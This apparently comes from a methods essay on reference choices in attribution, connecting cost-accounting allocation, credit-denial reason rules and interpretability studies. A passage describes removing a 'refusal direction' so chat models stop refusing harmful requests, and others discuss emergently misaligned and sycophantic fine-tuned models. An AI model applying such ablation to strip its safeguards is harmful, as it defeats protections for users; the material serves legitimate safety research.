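The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued in a 1969 study that the allocations in financial accounts are arbitrary, meaning that no one can conclusively justify one method over its rivals. In a 1974 study he added that they are incorrigible, meaning that no observation could verify or refute them. He concluded that accountants should stop making allocations.

Suppose a meatpacker buys a steer for $1,000 and sells the beef and the hide. One accountant splits the cost in proportion to sales value and charges $900 to the beef. Another splits it by weight and charges $930. No fact about the steer, the butchering or the market would show which accountant was right, whereas the sale of the hide could show that a forecast of $100 for its price was wrong.

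Only some statements about joint costs are incorrigible. "A system for navigation alone would cost $164 million" is a prediction that someone could test by building one. A statement about how much navigation adds to the cost of a system that already serves the other purposes can be tested the same way. But an accountant's claim that navigation's true share of the combined cost is $118 million is incorrigible, because nothing anyone could build would test it.

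The same distinction applies to the fraud monitor. An engineer can run it on a message with a link and no password request, and so can check every score in the calculation. The engineer can also check that the link adds 0.4 on average over both orders, since that is arithmetic on those scores. Thomas's objection applies if the engineer then says that the link is really responsible for 0.4 of the 0.7. Leave-one-out avoids the objection because it makes no claim about shares.

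A reference state can be wrong for a particular purpose, but it isn't true or false in itself. The average message and a message just below the threshold are both legitimate comparisons, and running the monitor will never show that one of them is the right one.

### Reasons to allocate without a true answer

Firms did not take Thomas's advice. In another chapter of Young's book, Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg describe a 1981 survey of 123 large firms, more than 80% of which divided common costs among their divisions. The firms' most common reason was to remind managers that these costs exist and that their divisions' earnings have to cover them. Like several others the chapter discusses, this reason doesn't require the shares to be true.

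Some reasons concern incentives. If a university pays a fixed fee for a long-distance telephone line, an extra call costs the university nothing but may delay other callers. Charging each caller part of the fee discourages unimportant calls. The university can judge the charge by whether delays get shorter, even if no fact determines how much of the fee each call "caused".

Cost allocation can also create bad incentives. The economist George Stigler warned that an allocation of common costs is irrational if it changes how much of a product a firm makes, because that decision should depend on marginal cost. Theodore Groves proved a related result about services that all divisions share, such as a computing center. If management doesn't know how much each division values the service, no method that charges the divisions exactly the full cost can both induce them to report their true demands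 and lead to the best level of service.

Accountants usually record what a firm paid for an asset, although economists would prefer the value of its best alternative use. Biddle and Steinberg explain this partly by legal liability and partly by the need for objective figures when firms write contracts and evaluate managers. For example, two parties who have agreed to split a cost by floor area can measure the floor without having to agree that floor area is the true basis.

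In a 1968 study of six diversified firms, changing the method of allocating common costs changed how the divisions ranked in performance. A manager whose bonus depended on that ranking would want the method settled before the results came in.

A third defense is fairness. Young suggests testing a fairness principle empirically, by whether it would persuade parties with different interests to agree to it voluntarily. Biddle and Steinberg mention a suggestion that managers may find it easier to agree on axioms than on a method. Another proposal uses the Shapley value so that managers don't have to bargain. It gives each manager what they would expect to get from bargaining, but only under certain assumptions about their preferences, including that they see themselves as equally good bargainers. Critics doubted that managers often see themselves this way.

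Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, concludes that no accounting scheme can serve every purpose. A tax accountant wants a low tax bill, an executive wants to delegate decisions safely, and an economist wants an allocation that doesn't distort output. Shubik adds that "one individual's decision variables are another individual's parameters". This supports Sundararajan and Najmi's advice to hold fixed whatever the person asking can't change.

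### Which reasons apply to models

Incentives are a reason to divide credit among people who supply training data, but not among pixels or neurons, which don't respond to it. However, suppliers can respond in unwelcome ways. Paying them by Data Shapley scores, for example, would encourage them to sell extra copies of a document, since each copy earns its own share of the credit.

The parties to a contract can settle the reference by agreeing on it in advance. For instance, a developer and a data supplier could agree to measure the data's value against the model before fine-tuning. The supplier could later check the calculation without having to accept that the earlier model was the only sensible reference. This doesn't help an engineer who wants to know why a monitor flagged a message, because no agreement can determine what the monitor responds to.

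Fairness matters when attributions decide who pays a penalty or receives a payment. Young's test is harder to apply to a person affected by an automated decision. A rejected borrower has a strong interest in the explanation but had no part in choosing the reference it uses.

Engineers often have a better defense than any of these, because they can treat an attribution as a prediction and test it. When Paulo and colleagues retrained without the highest-ranked examples, an unchanged misalignment rate would have counted against the ranking. The Authority could not run such a test, because it would have required building a second set of dams on the Tennessee River to serve navigation alone.

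### Disclosure by government contractors

Regulators can also let people choose a method but require them to disclose it and apply it consistently. The US Cost Accounting Standards take this approach to much of what federal contractors charge. Certain contractors must file a statement of how they allocate costs, follow those practices consistently, and account for the effect on their contracts when they change those practices.

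Suppose a contractor has $10 million of overhead to divide between a government contract that reimburses costs and fixed-price commercial work. The government work takes 40% of the labor hours and 60% of the floor space. Dividing the overhead by floor space instead of labor hours would raise the government's bill from $4 million to $6 million for the same work. If the contractor has already disclosed that it uses labor hours, the government can see the switch and ask the contractor to account for the extra $2 million.

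Such a rule is compatible with Thomas's objection because it doesn't assume that either basis is the true one. It stops the contractor from picking whichever basis pays better each year. Similarly, whenever a lender changes the reference it uses for attributions, it could explain a sample of old decisions with both the old reference and the new one. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a change in the reported reasons for a change in the model.

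### Reasons for denying credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would be puzzled by how it relates to creditworthiness.

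A credit scoring system gives an applicant points for each factor and compares the total with a minimum passing score. The interpretation describes two ways to select the reasons for a denial. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". A lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

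An invented example shows that the two can disagree. Suppose the system scores only credit history and debt, with more points for less debt, and that the minimum passing score is 45:

| | Credit history | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Average near the passing score | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | **20** | 15 | 35 |
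| Shortfall from those near the passing score | 4 | **12** | 16 |

The main reason for the rejection is credit history in the first comparison and debt in the second. In this example, applicants who barely pass also tend to have weak credit histories, so a weak history does little to distinguish the rejected applicant from them. Those applicants pass because their debt scores are better.

Changing the allocation rule can't resolve the disagreement. The total is a sum of separate scores, so Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley would both produce the shortfalls in the table.

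The comparison with people near the passing score seems more useful to an applicant who wants to be approved next time, but acting on it may not be enough. Raising the debt score to that group's average would bring the total to 42, which still fails, while raising the credit history score to the average of all applicants would bring it to 50, which passes. The applicant's best choice also depends on how hard each change would be, which neither average measures.

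With only two factors, a lender would probably list both. With a dozen, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors the applicant is told about. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A factor that ranks third in one comparison and seventh in the other could therefore appear in one notice but not the other. The ban on leaving out a principal reason doesn't prevent this, because which factors count as principal depends on the comparison.

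The notice may not reveal any of this, because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads "credit history" can't tell which group the lender used for comparison.

The date of the averages can also matter, because the interpretation allows lenders to calculate them either while developing the system or while using it. Suppose the averages for all applicants were 30 and 35 when the lender built the system but are now 24 and 36. The applicant's shortfalls are now 14 on credit history and 16 on debt, so the main reason switches from history to debt even though the lender still compares the applicant with all applicants.

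Some denials don't depend on a comparison group. Under the interpretation, a lender that automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

The interpretation is harder to apply to machine-learning models. Its two methods assume that each factor has its own score, which a model with interactions doesn't provide. The lender must first choose an allocation rule and a way of filling in absent features, and different choices can produce different reasons even with the same comparison group. It is then unclear which results the lender's must resemble to count as substantially similar.

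The interpretation still permitted both comparison groups in late August 2026, after amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21. The amendments concern other matters. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes to liability for unintended discriminatory effects, to the ban on discouraging applicants, and to special-purpose credit programs. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a consumer-law group's more critical account, describes the same three changes.

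## How AI researchers justify and report their reference states

Researchers who study AI models choose their own references, whereas Regulation B's official interpretation describes two groups of applicants that lenders may use for comparison. If researchers explain their choice, they usually do so in a few lines of the paper or its appendix. They may argue that the reference is neutral, stays close to normal data, matches the question, or is used by other researchers, or that the result holds with other references too.

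### Neutral references

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* carefully justifies its baseline as neutral. The study looks for the attention heads that two Llama models use to classify Indonesian text as positive, negative or neutral. The method it builds on compared each head with its average over altered prompts, such as the same sentence with a different name, but ordinary writing rarely has an obvious altered version. The study therefore averages each head over 75 Indonesian texts, with equal numbers for each label so that the average doesn't favor one answer. It describes the result as approximating a "neutral operating point".

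Averaging a head's activation over equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative texts doesn't guarantee a neutral baseline. If the activation is 3 on positive texts, 0 on neutral ones and −1 on negative ones, the average is about 0.7, which may push the model toward "positive". An analyst can check by setting every head to its average and seeing which label the model prefers. A strong preference would count against the claim that the baseline is neutral.

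A reference can also be neutral in one respect and not in another. The study reuses the Indonesian averages when it tests the same heads on Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. If a head encodes the language of the text, ablating it on a Buginese text inserts a signal for Indonesian. The measured effect then combines the change of language with the loss of sentiment information.

### References close to normal data

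In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small finds the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Their prompts followed a few templates, so they could average each head's activation over prompts with the same structure. *Thinking Sparks!* notes that a well-matched average of this kind preserves the structure the prompts share.

This defense depends on the prompts being comparable, but *Thinking Sparks!* studies open-ended mathematics, where prompts differ in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. The thirtieth word may be part of the question in one prompt and part of an equation in another, so an average over the two may not resemble either one.

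An analyst can test the defense by measuring how often the replacement falls outside the natural range. The defense fails if this happens often, as it did for one of the two heads that Ahmad and colleagues checked in GPT-2 Small.

A 2024 study of refusal shows how a reference value can fall outside normal data. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in chat models' activations that largely controls whether the models refuse a request. They located it by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, but removed it by setting the activation along that direction to zero. Suppose the average along the direction is 8 for harmful instructions and 3 for harmless ones. Zero is then a value that neither kind of instruction normally produces, whereas a reference of 3 would make a harmful instruction look harmless along this direction. The models did stop refusing, which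 is good evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence about how much of the effect comes from losing the difference between harmful and harmless.

### References that match the question

*Thinking Sparks!* defends zeroing by pointing to its question: "What happens if this discovered head group is completely turned off?" The paper compares models before and after training for mathematical reasoning, and looks for heads that join the circuit only after that training. It calls these reasoning heads. It then zeroes five to ten heads at a time and measures the percentage of competition problems the model solves. These are some of the results for two sizes of a distilled DeepSeek model:

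| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Zeroing the heads is the right way to answer the question as the paper puts it, but this justifies the choice only if the conclusion answers the same question. The paper's appendix limits its claim to whether the heads are necessary under complete removal, while the main text calls a change in performance strong causal evidence that they are a critical part of the new reasoning circuit.

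Zeroing the trivia heads in the smaller model brought every score to zero. That result accurately describes the effect of turning them off, but it doesn't show that those heads do mathematics. Zeroing may instead have removed a constant signal that the rest of the network needs to produce sensible text.

The larger model's results on AIME 2024 provide no evidence that the reasoning heads are necessary, even in the narrow sense. Its score rose by 13.3 points without them, or four more problems out of 30. The paper suggests that some heads confuse the model. That may be right, but chance can change the score a lot on a test with only 30 problems.

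### Conventional references

Dupre la Tour and Mossing defend their use of average activations by calling it the "standard formulation" for attribution in language models. Following a convention makes results easier to compare and leaves researchers less freedom to pick a reference that gives the answer they prefer. But the field may have more than one convention, or the usual choice may hide the effect under study.

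Anthropic's work illustrates both problems. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace part of a language model with a large set of more interpretable features and draw a graph of how the active ones affect each other on a given prompt. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. A feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing links, so the formula in effect compares each feature with being switched off. The researchers justify the formula by linearity. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so the contributions to each feature simply add up.

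Zero is a sensible default here because only about a hundred of up to 30 million features are active at each word. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also use a large dictionary of features, but they ignore the step that switches features on and off. They measure how far the model's activation points in each feature's direction. This value is rarely exactly zero, so an average is a better baseline for their method.

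The zero reference fails when a feature matters because it is inactive. A companion paper by the Anthropic team found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model answers a question it should have declined, an analyst needs to know why these features are inactive, but the graph omits inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues report that the team found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison replaced the zero reference with one that suited the question.

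### Results that hold with other references

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* chose its circuits with mean ablation and used zeroing only as a sensitivity check. The table gives the share of the model's original accuracy lost when researchers ablate each group of heads, averaged over five languages. The comparison group is whichever of three groups of other heads caused the largest loss when ablated.

| Model | Circuit, mean | Comparison group, mean | Circuit, zero | Comparison group, zero |
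|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 37.3% | 13.9% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 29.9% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 9.0% |

Ablating the circuit does the most damage in every case, so the main conclusion holds. But its lead shrinks from 23 points under mean ablation to 15 under zeroing in the smaller model, and from 16 to 7 in the larger one. Part of the shrinkage may come from how the circuits were selected. The researchers pruned them using scores under mean ablation, which gave them an advantage when the test also used mean ablation. Zeroing didn't give them that advantage, so passing that test is stronger evidence for the circuits.

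The strength of this defense depends on which alternatives researchers test. Zero and the average are both fixed values, so getting the same result with both doesn't show what would happen with an activation borrowed from another input. Han and colleagues included borrowed activations, so the agreement they found on their main conclusion is stronger support for it.

### Seven works compared

| Work | Reference | Reason given | Alternatives tried or suggested | Limits admitted |
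|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Sparks!* | Zero | Shows what happens when heads are turned off | Mean ablation, in a pilot | Shows necessity only under complete removal |
| *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* | Average over label-balanced text | Roughly neutral between labels | Zero, as a sensitivity check | Scores may depend on the reference |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Average over many prompts | Standard formulation | A different way of ranking features, but no second reference | Estimate is poor if the gradient changes on the way to the reference |
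| Ameisen and colleagues | Zero, implied by the formula | Contributions add up exactly | Pairs of contrasting prompts | Graph leaves out inactive features |
| Han and colleagues | Activation from a paired input | Zero and average values can create unusual states | Zero and average, on one of six models | Pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | The same training run without some examples | Holds random variation between runs fixed | Removing larger shares of the data | Predictions get worse as more data is removed |
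| Sundararajan and Najmi | An applicant with the same unchangeable traits | Credits only what the applicant can change | Averaging over many references | Sometimes no single choice is compelling |

Most of these works give a respectable reason for their choice of reference and admit a real limit. They differ more in which alternatives they tried. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* and Han and colleagues reran their main tests with another reference and published both sets of results. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their ranking of features with one based on how much each feature's activation differed between a misaligned model and an aligned one. They found more features that changed the model's behavior with their own ranking. This supports their method as a whole, but it doesn't test the choice of reference, because the two rankings differed in much more than the reference.

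### The 2026 reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a single prediction among input features. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, and the reference. The next four cover the method: how absent features get their values, which path or sampling scheme the method follows, which axioms it satisfies, and how accurate the calculation is. For the last three, authors should provide evidence: a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and a list of known problems that might apply.

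Under the item on references, authors name the value they used or, if they averaged over many, the distribution and the number of samples. They don't have to explain why they chose it or report what result another reference would give. One worked example is a credit-risk model, with 1,000 references drawn from the training data. A lender could copy that entry and comply without explaining why it compared a rejected applicant with everyone in the data instead of with accepted applicants.

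Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution's dependence on the reference is a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present the result as the one correct answer. They are right that dependence alone isn't an error, but their standard is too lenient because a researcher can disclose a reference and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support, as with the trivia heads.

The checklist excludes research on internal components and training data. Sarpong and Commey's reason for leaving out components is that such research asks what a model computes and doesn't produce a score for each feature. Attribution patching does produce a score for each component, however, and its users have to choose a reference just as others do. A version for components would also need to ask:

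- which prompts supplied the replacement activation, and whether researchers matched them by word position
- whether the test removed a component from a working run or restored it to a broken one
- which parts of the network could respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions, for example, so their tests leave out any effect that works by changing attention.

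An author who attributes a model's behavior to its training data would need to say whether they delete, replace or relabel examples to make the reference dataset, whether training restarts from the beginning, and whether the score describes one training run or an average over many.

The survey says that users "rarely see" the choices behind an attribution, but it doesn't measure how often papers leave out the reference. Its 105 sources were chosen for their role in the taxonomy, not as a representative sample. The seven works in the table can't show how common the omission is either. A proper estimate would need a random sample of papers, with at least two readers checking each one for a stated reference, a reason for choosing it and a second result.

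### A minimum disclosure for a safety finding

Most authors may not complete all ten items, and the list still omits the reason for choosing the reference and the result under a second one. A shorter disclosure could include both, along with the reference, the total being divided, and the decision that would change if the two results disagreed.

The total deserves its own entry because a percentage means little without it. In the keep-only test from *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, the three comparison groups in the smaller model kept between 82% and 88% of the original accuracy on Buginese text. But the original accuracy was only 39%, and guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time, so guessing would keep roughly 85% of the original accuracy.

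The five items can be filled in for the study by Dupre la Tour and Mossing. Their misaligned model was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and they chose their 100 candidate features using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Reference | The average activation over a large set of prompts |
| Reason | The standard formulation |
| Total being divided | The gap in log-loss (how improbable the model finds a text) between the two completions. The scores don't add up to a total, because feature directions overlap |
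| Result under a second reference | Not reported |
| Decision that would change | Which 100 features to test |

The fourth row would be cheap to fill in. Let $a$ be the model's activation at a word of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the log-loss on the misaligned and aligned completions. Both completions follow the same prompt, so $a$ is the same for both, and subtracting one attribution from the other gives

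$$\Delta_i = -\bigl((g-g')\cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

The subtraction avoids the detour problem, which arises only when the two actual states differ, but the formula still contains the reference $\bar a$. The gradients don't depend on $\bar a$, so an analyst could try a second reference by changing one number per feature, without running the model again.

Three invented features show how much the choice of reference could change the scores. A feature's "push" is how much one more unit of its activation favors the misaligned completion. Its score is the push multiplied by the activation's distance from the reference.

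| Feature | Activation | Average | Push | Score from the average | Score from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strongly active | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Active on this prompt only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Normally active but now off | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Switching between the two references reverses the ranking. The third feature normally holds the misaligned completion back, and a zero reference gives it no credit for being off. Such features probably matter in practice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* links emergent misalignment to features that became less active as well as features that became more active, and turning several of the less active ones back up made misaligned models behave better. The average is therefore a better main reference than zero for this purpose, and its ability to detect suppressed features would be a stronger reason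 for using it than convention. The original model's average activation on the same prompts would be a useful second reference, because it would direct credit toward what fine-tuning changed.

The study's most striking finding would probably hold whatever reference was used. One feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first both for this model and for another that validated users' beliefs too readily. Turning it up produced a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. These tests don't use the average activation, so a developer can decide to monitor that feature without relying on the average, but a developer who treats the top 100 features as a complete list does rely on it. If two references produced lists that shared 95 features, the choice between them would hardly matter, but if the lists shared only 40, the developer should test all 160 features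 that appear on either one.

### Testing many references and reporting one

Asking for more references creates a risk, because a researcher who tries several can report whichever gives the most interesting result. Suppose a component has no real effect, but each of six references has a 5% chance of producing a false one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false effect is 26%. Real references tend to agree more than independent ones would, so the chance would be lower, but still at least 5%.

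*Thinking Sparks!* reports a pilot that used mean ablation on the AMC problems. Ablating reasoning heads and ablating heads from the original model's circuit both lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper openly gives this weak separation as one reason for using zeroing instead. A researcher who picks a reference because it separates two groups can't then treat the separation as independent evidence that the groups differ. Zeroing did separate the two groups on AMC, but removing the original model's heads did more damage, which goes against the paper's argument.

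The choice of measure raises the same problem. When *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* selected its circuits, it gave 70% of the weight to how well a circuit works alone and 30% to the damage from removing it. Under zeroing, the near-zero heads averaged 69.9% on the first measure, higher than the 64.0% for the three-billion-parameter model's circuit, and the paper treats the second measure as more informative for this check. Interference between heads is a fair reason to do so, but the argument would be stronger if the paper had also favored the second measure when selecting circuits.

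Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by setting features to the negative of their normal activation. In a linear system, this has twice the effect of setting them to zero. For each group of features in one experiment, they also reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They disclose both choices. The results are still useful for checking the direction of an effect, but they are a poor guide to its size.

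Researchers could address this by fixing their references before computing any scores. They would write down a main reference, one or two alternatives, the measure of success and what would count as disagreement, and then report every result. Testing many references is also less risky if researchers claim an effect only when all of them agree. In the example with six references, the chance of a false finding under that rule is at most 5%, however closely the references are related. But a single unsuitable reference can then prevent researchers from claiming a real effect, so they need a reason for including each one.

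Committing to a reference in advance is harder in exploratory work. The Anthropic team found the "can't answer" features only after thinking to compare a real name with an invented one. Researchers can still choose the reference on one set of prompts, fix it, and report results on another. This guards against a reference that happened to work well on the first set, but it can't correct a systematic error. For example, if zeroing a head removes a constant that the network depends on, it will do so on the new prompts too.
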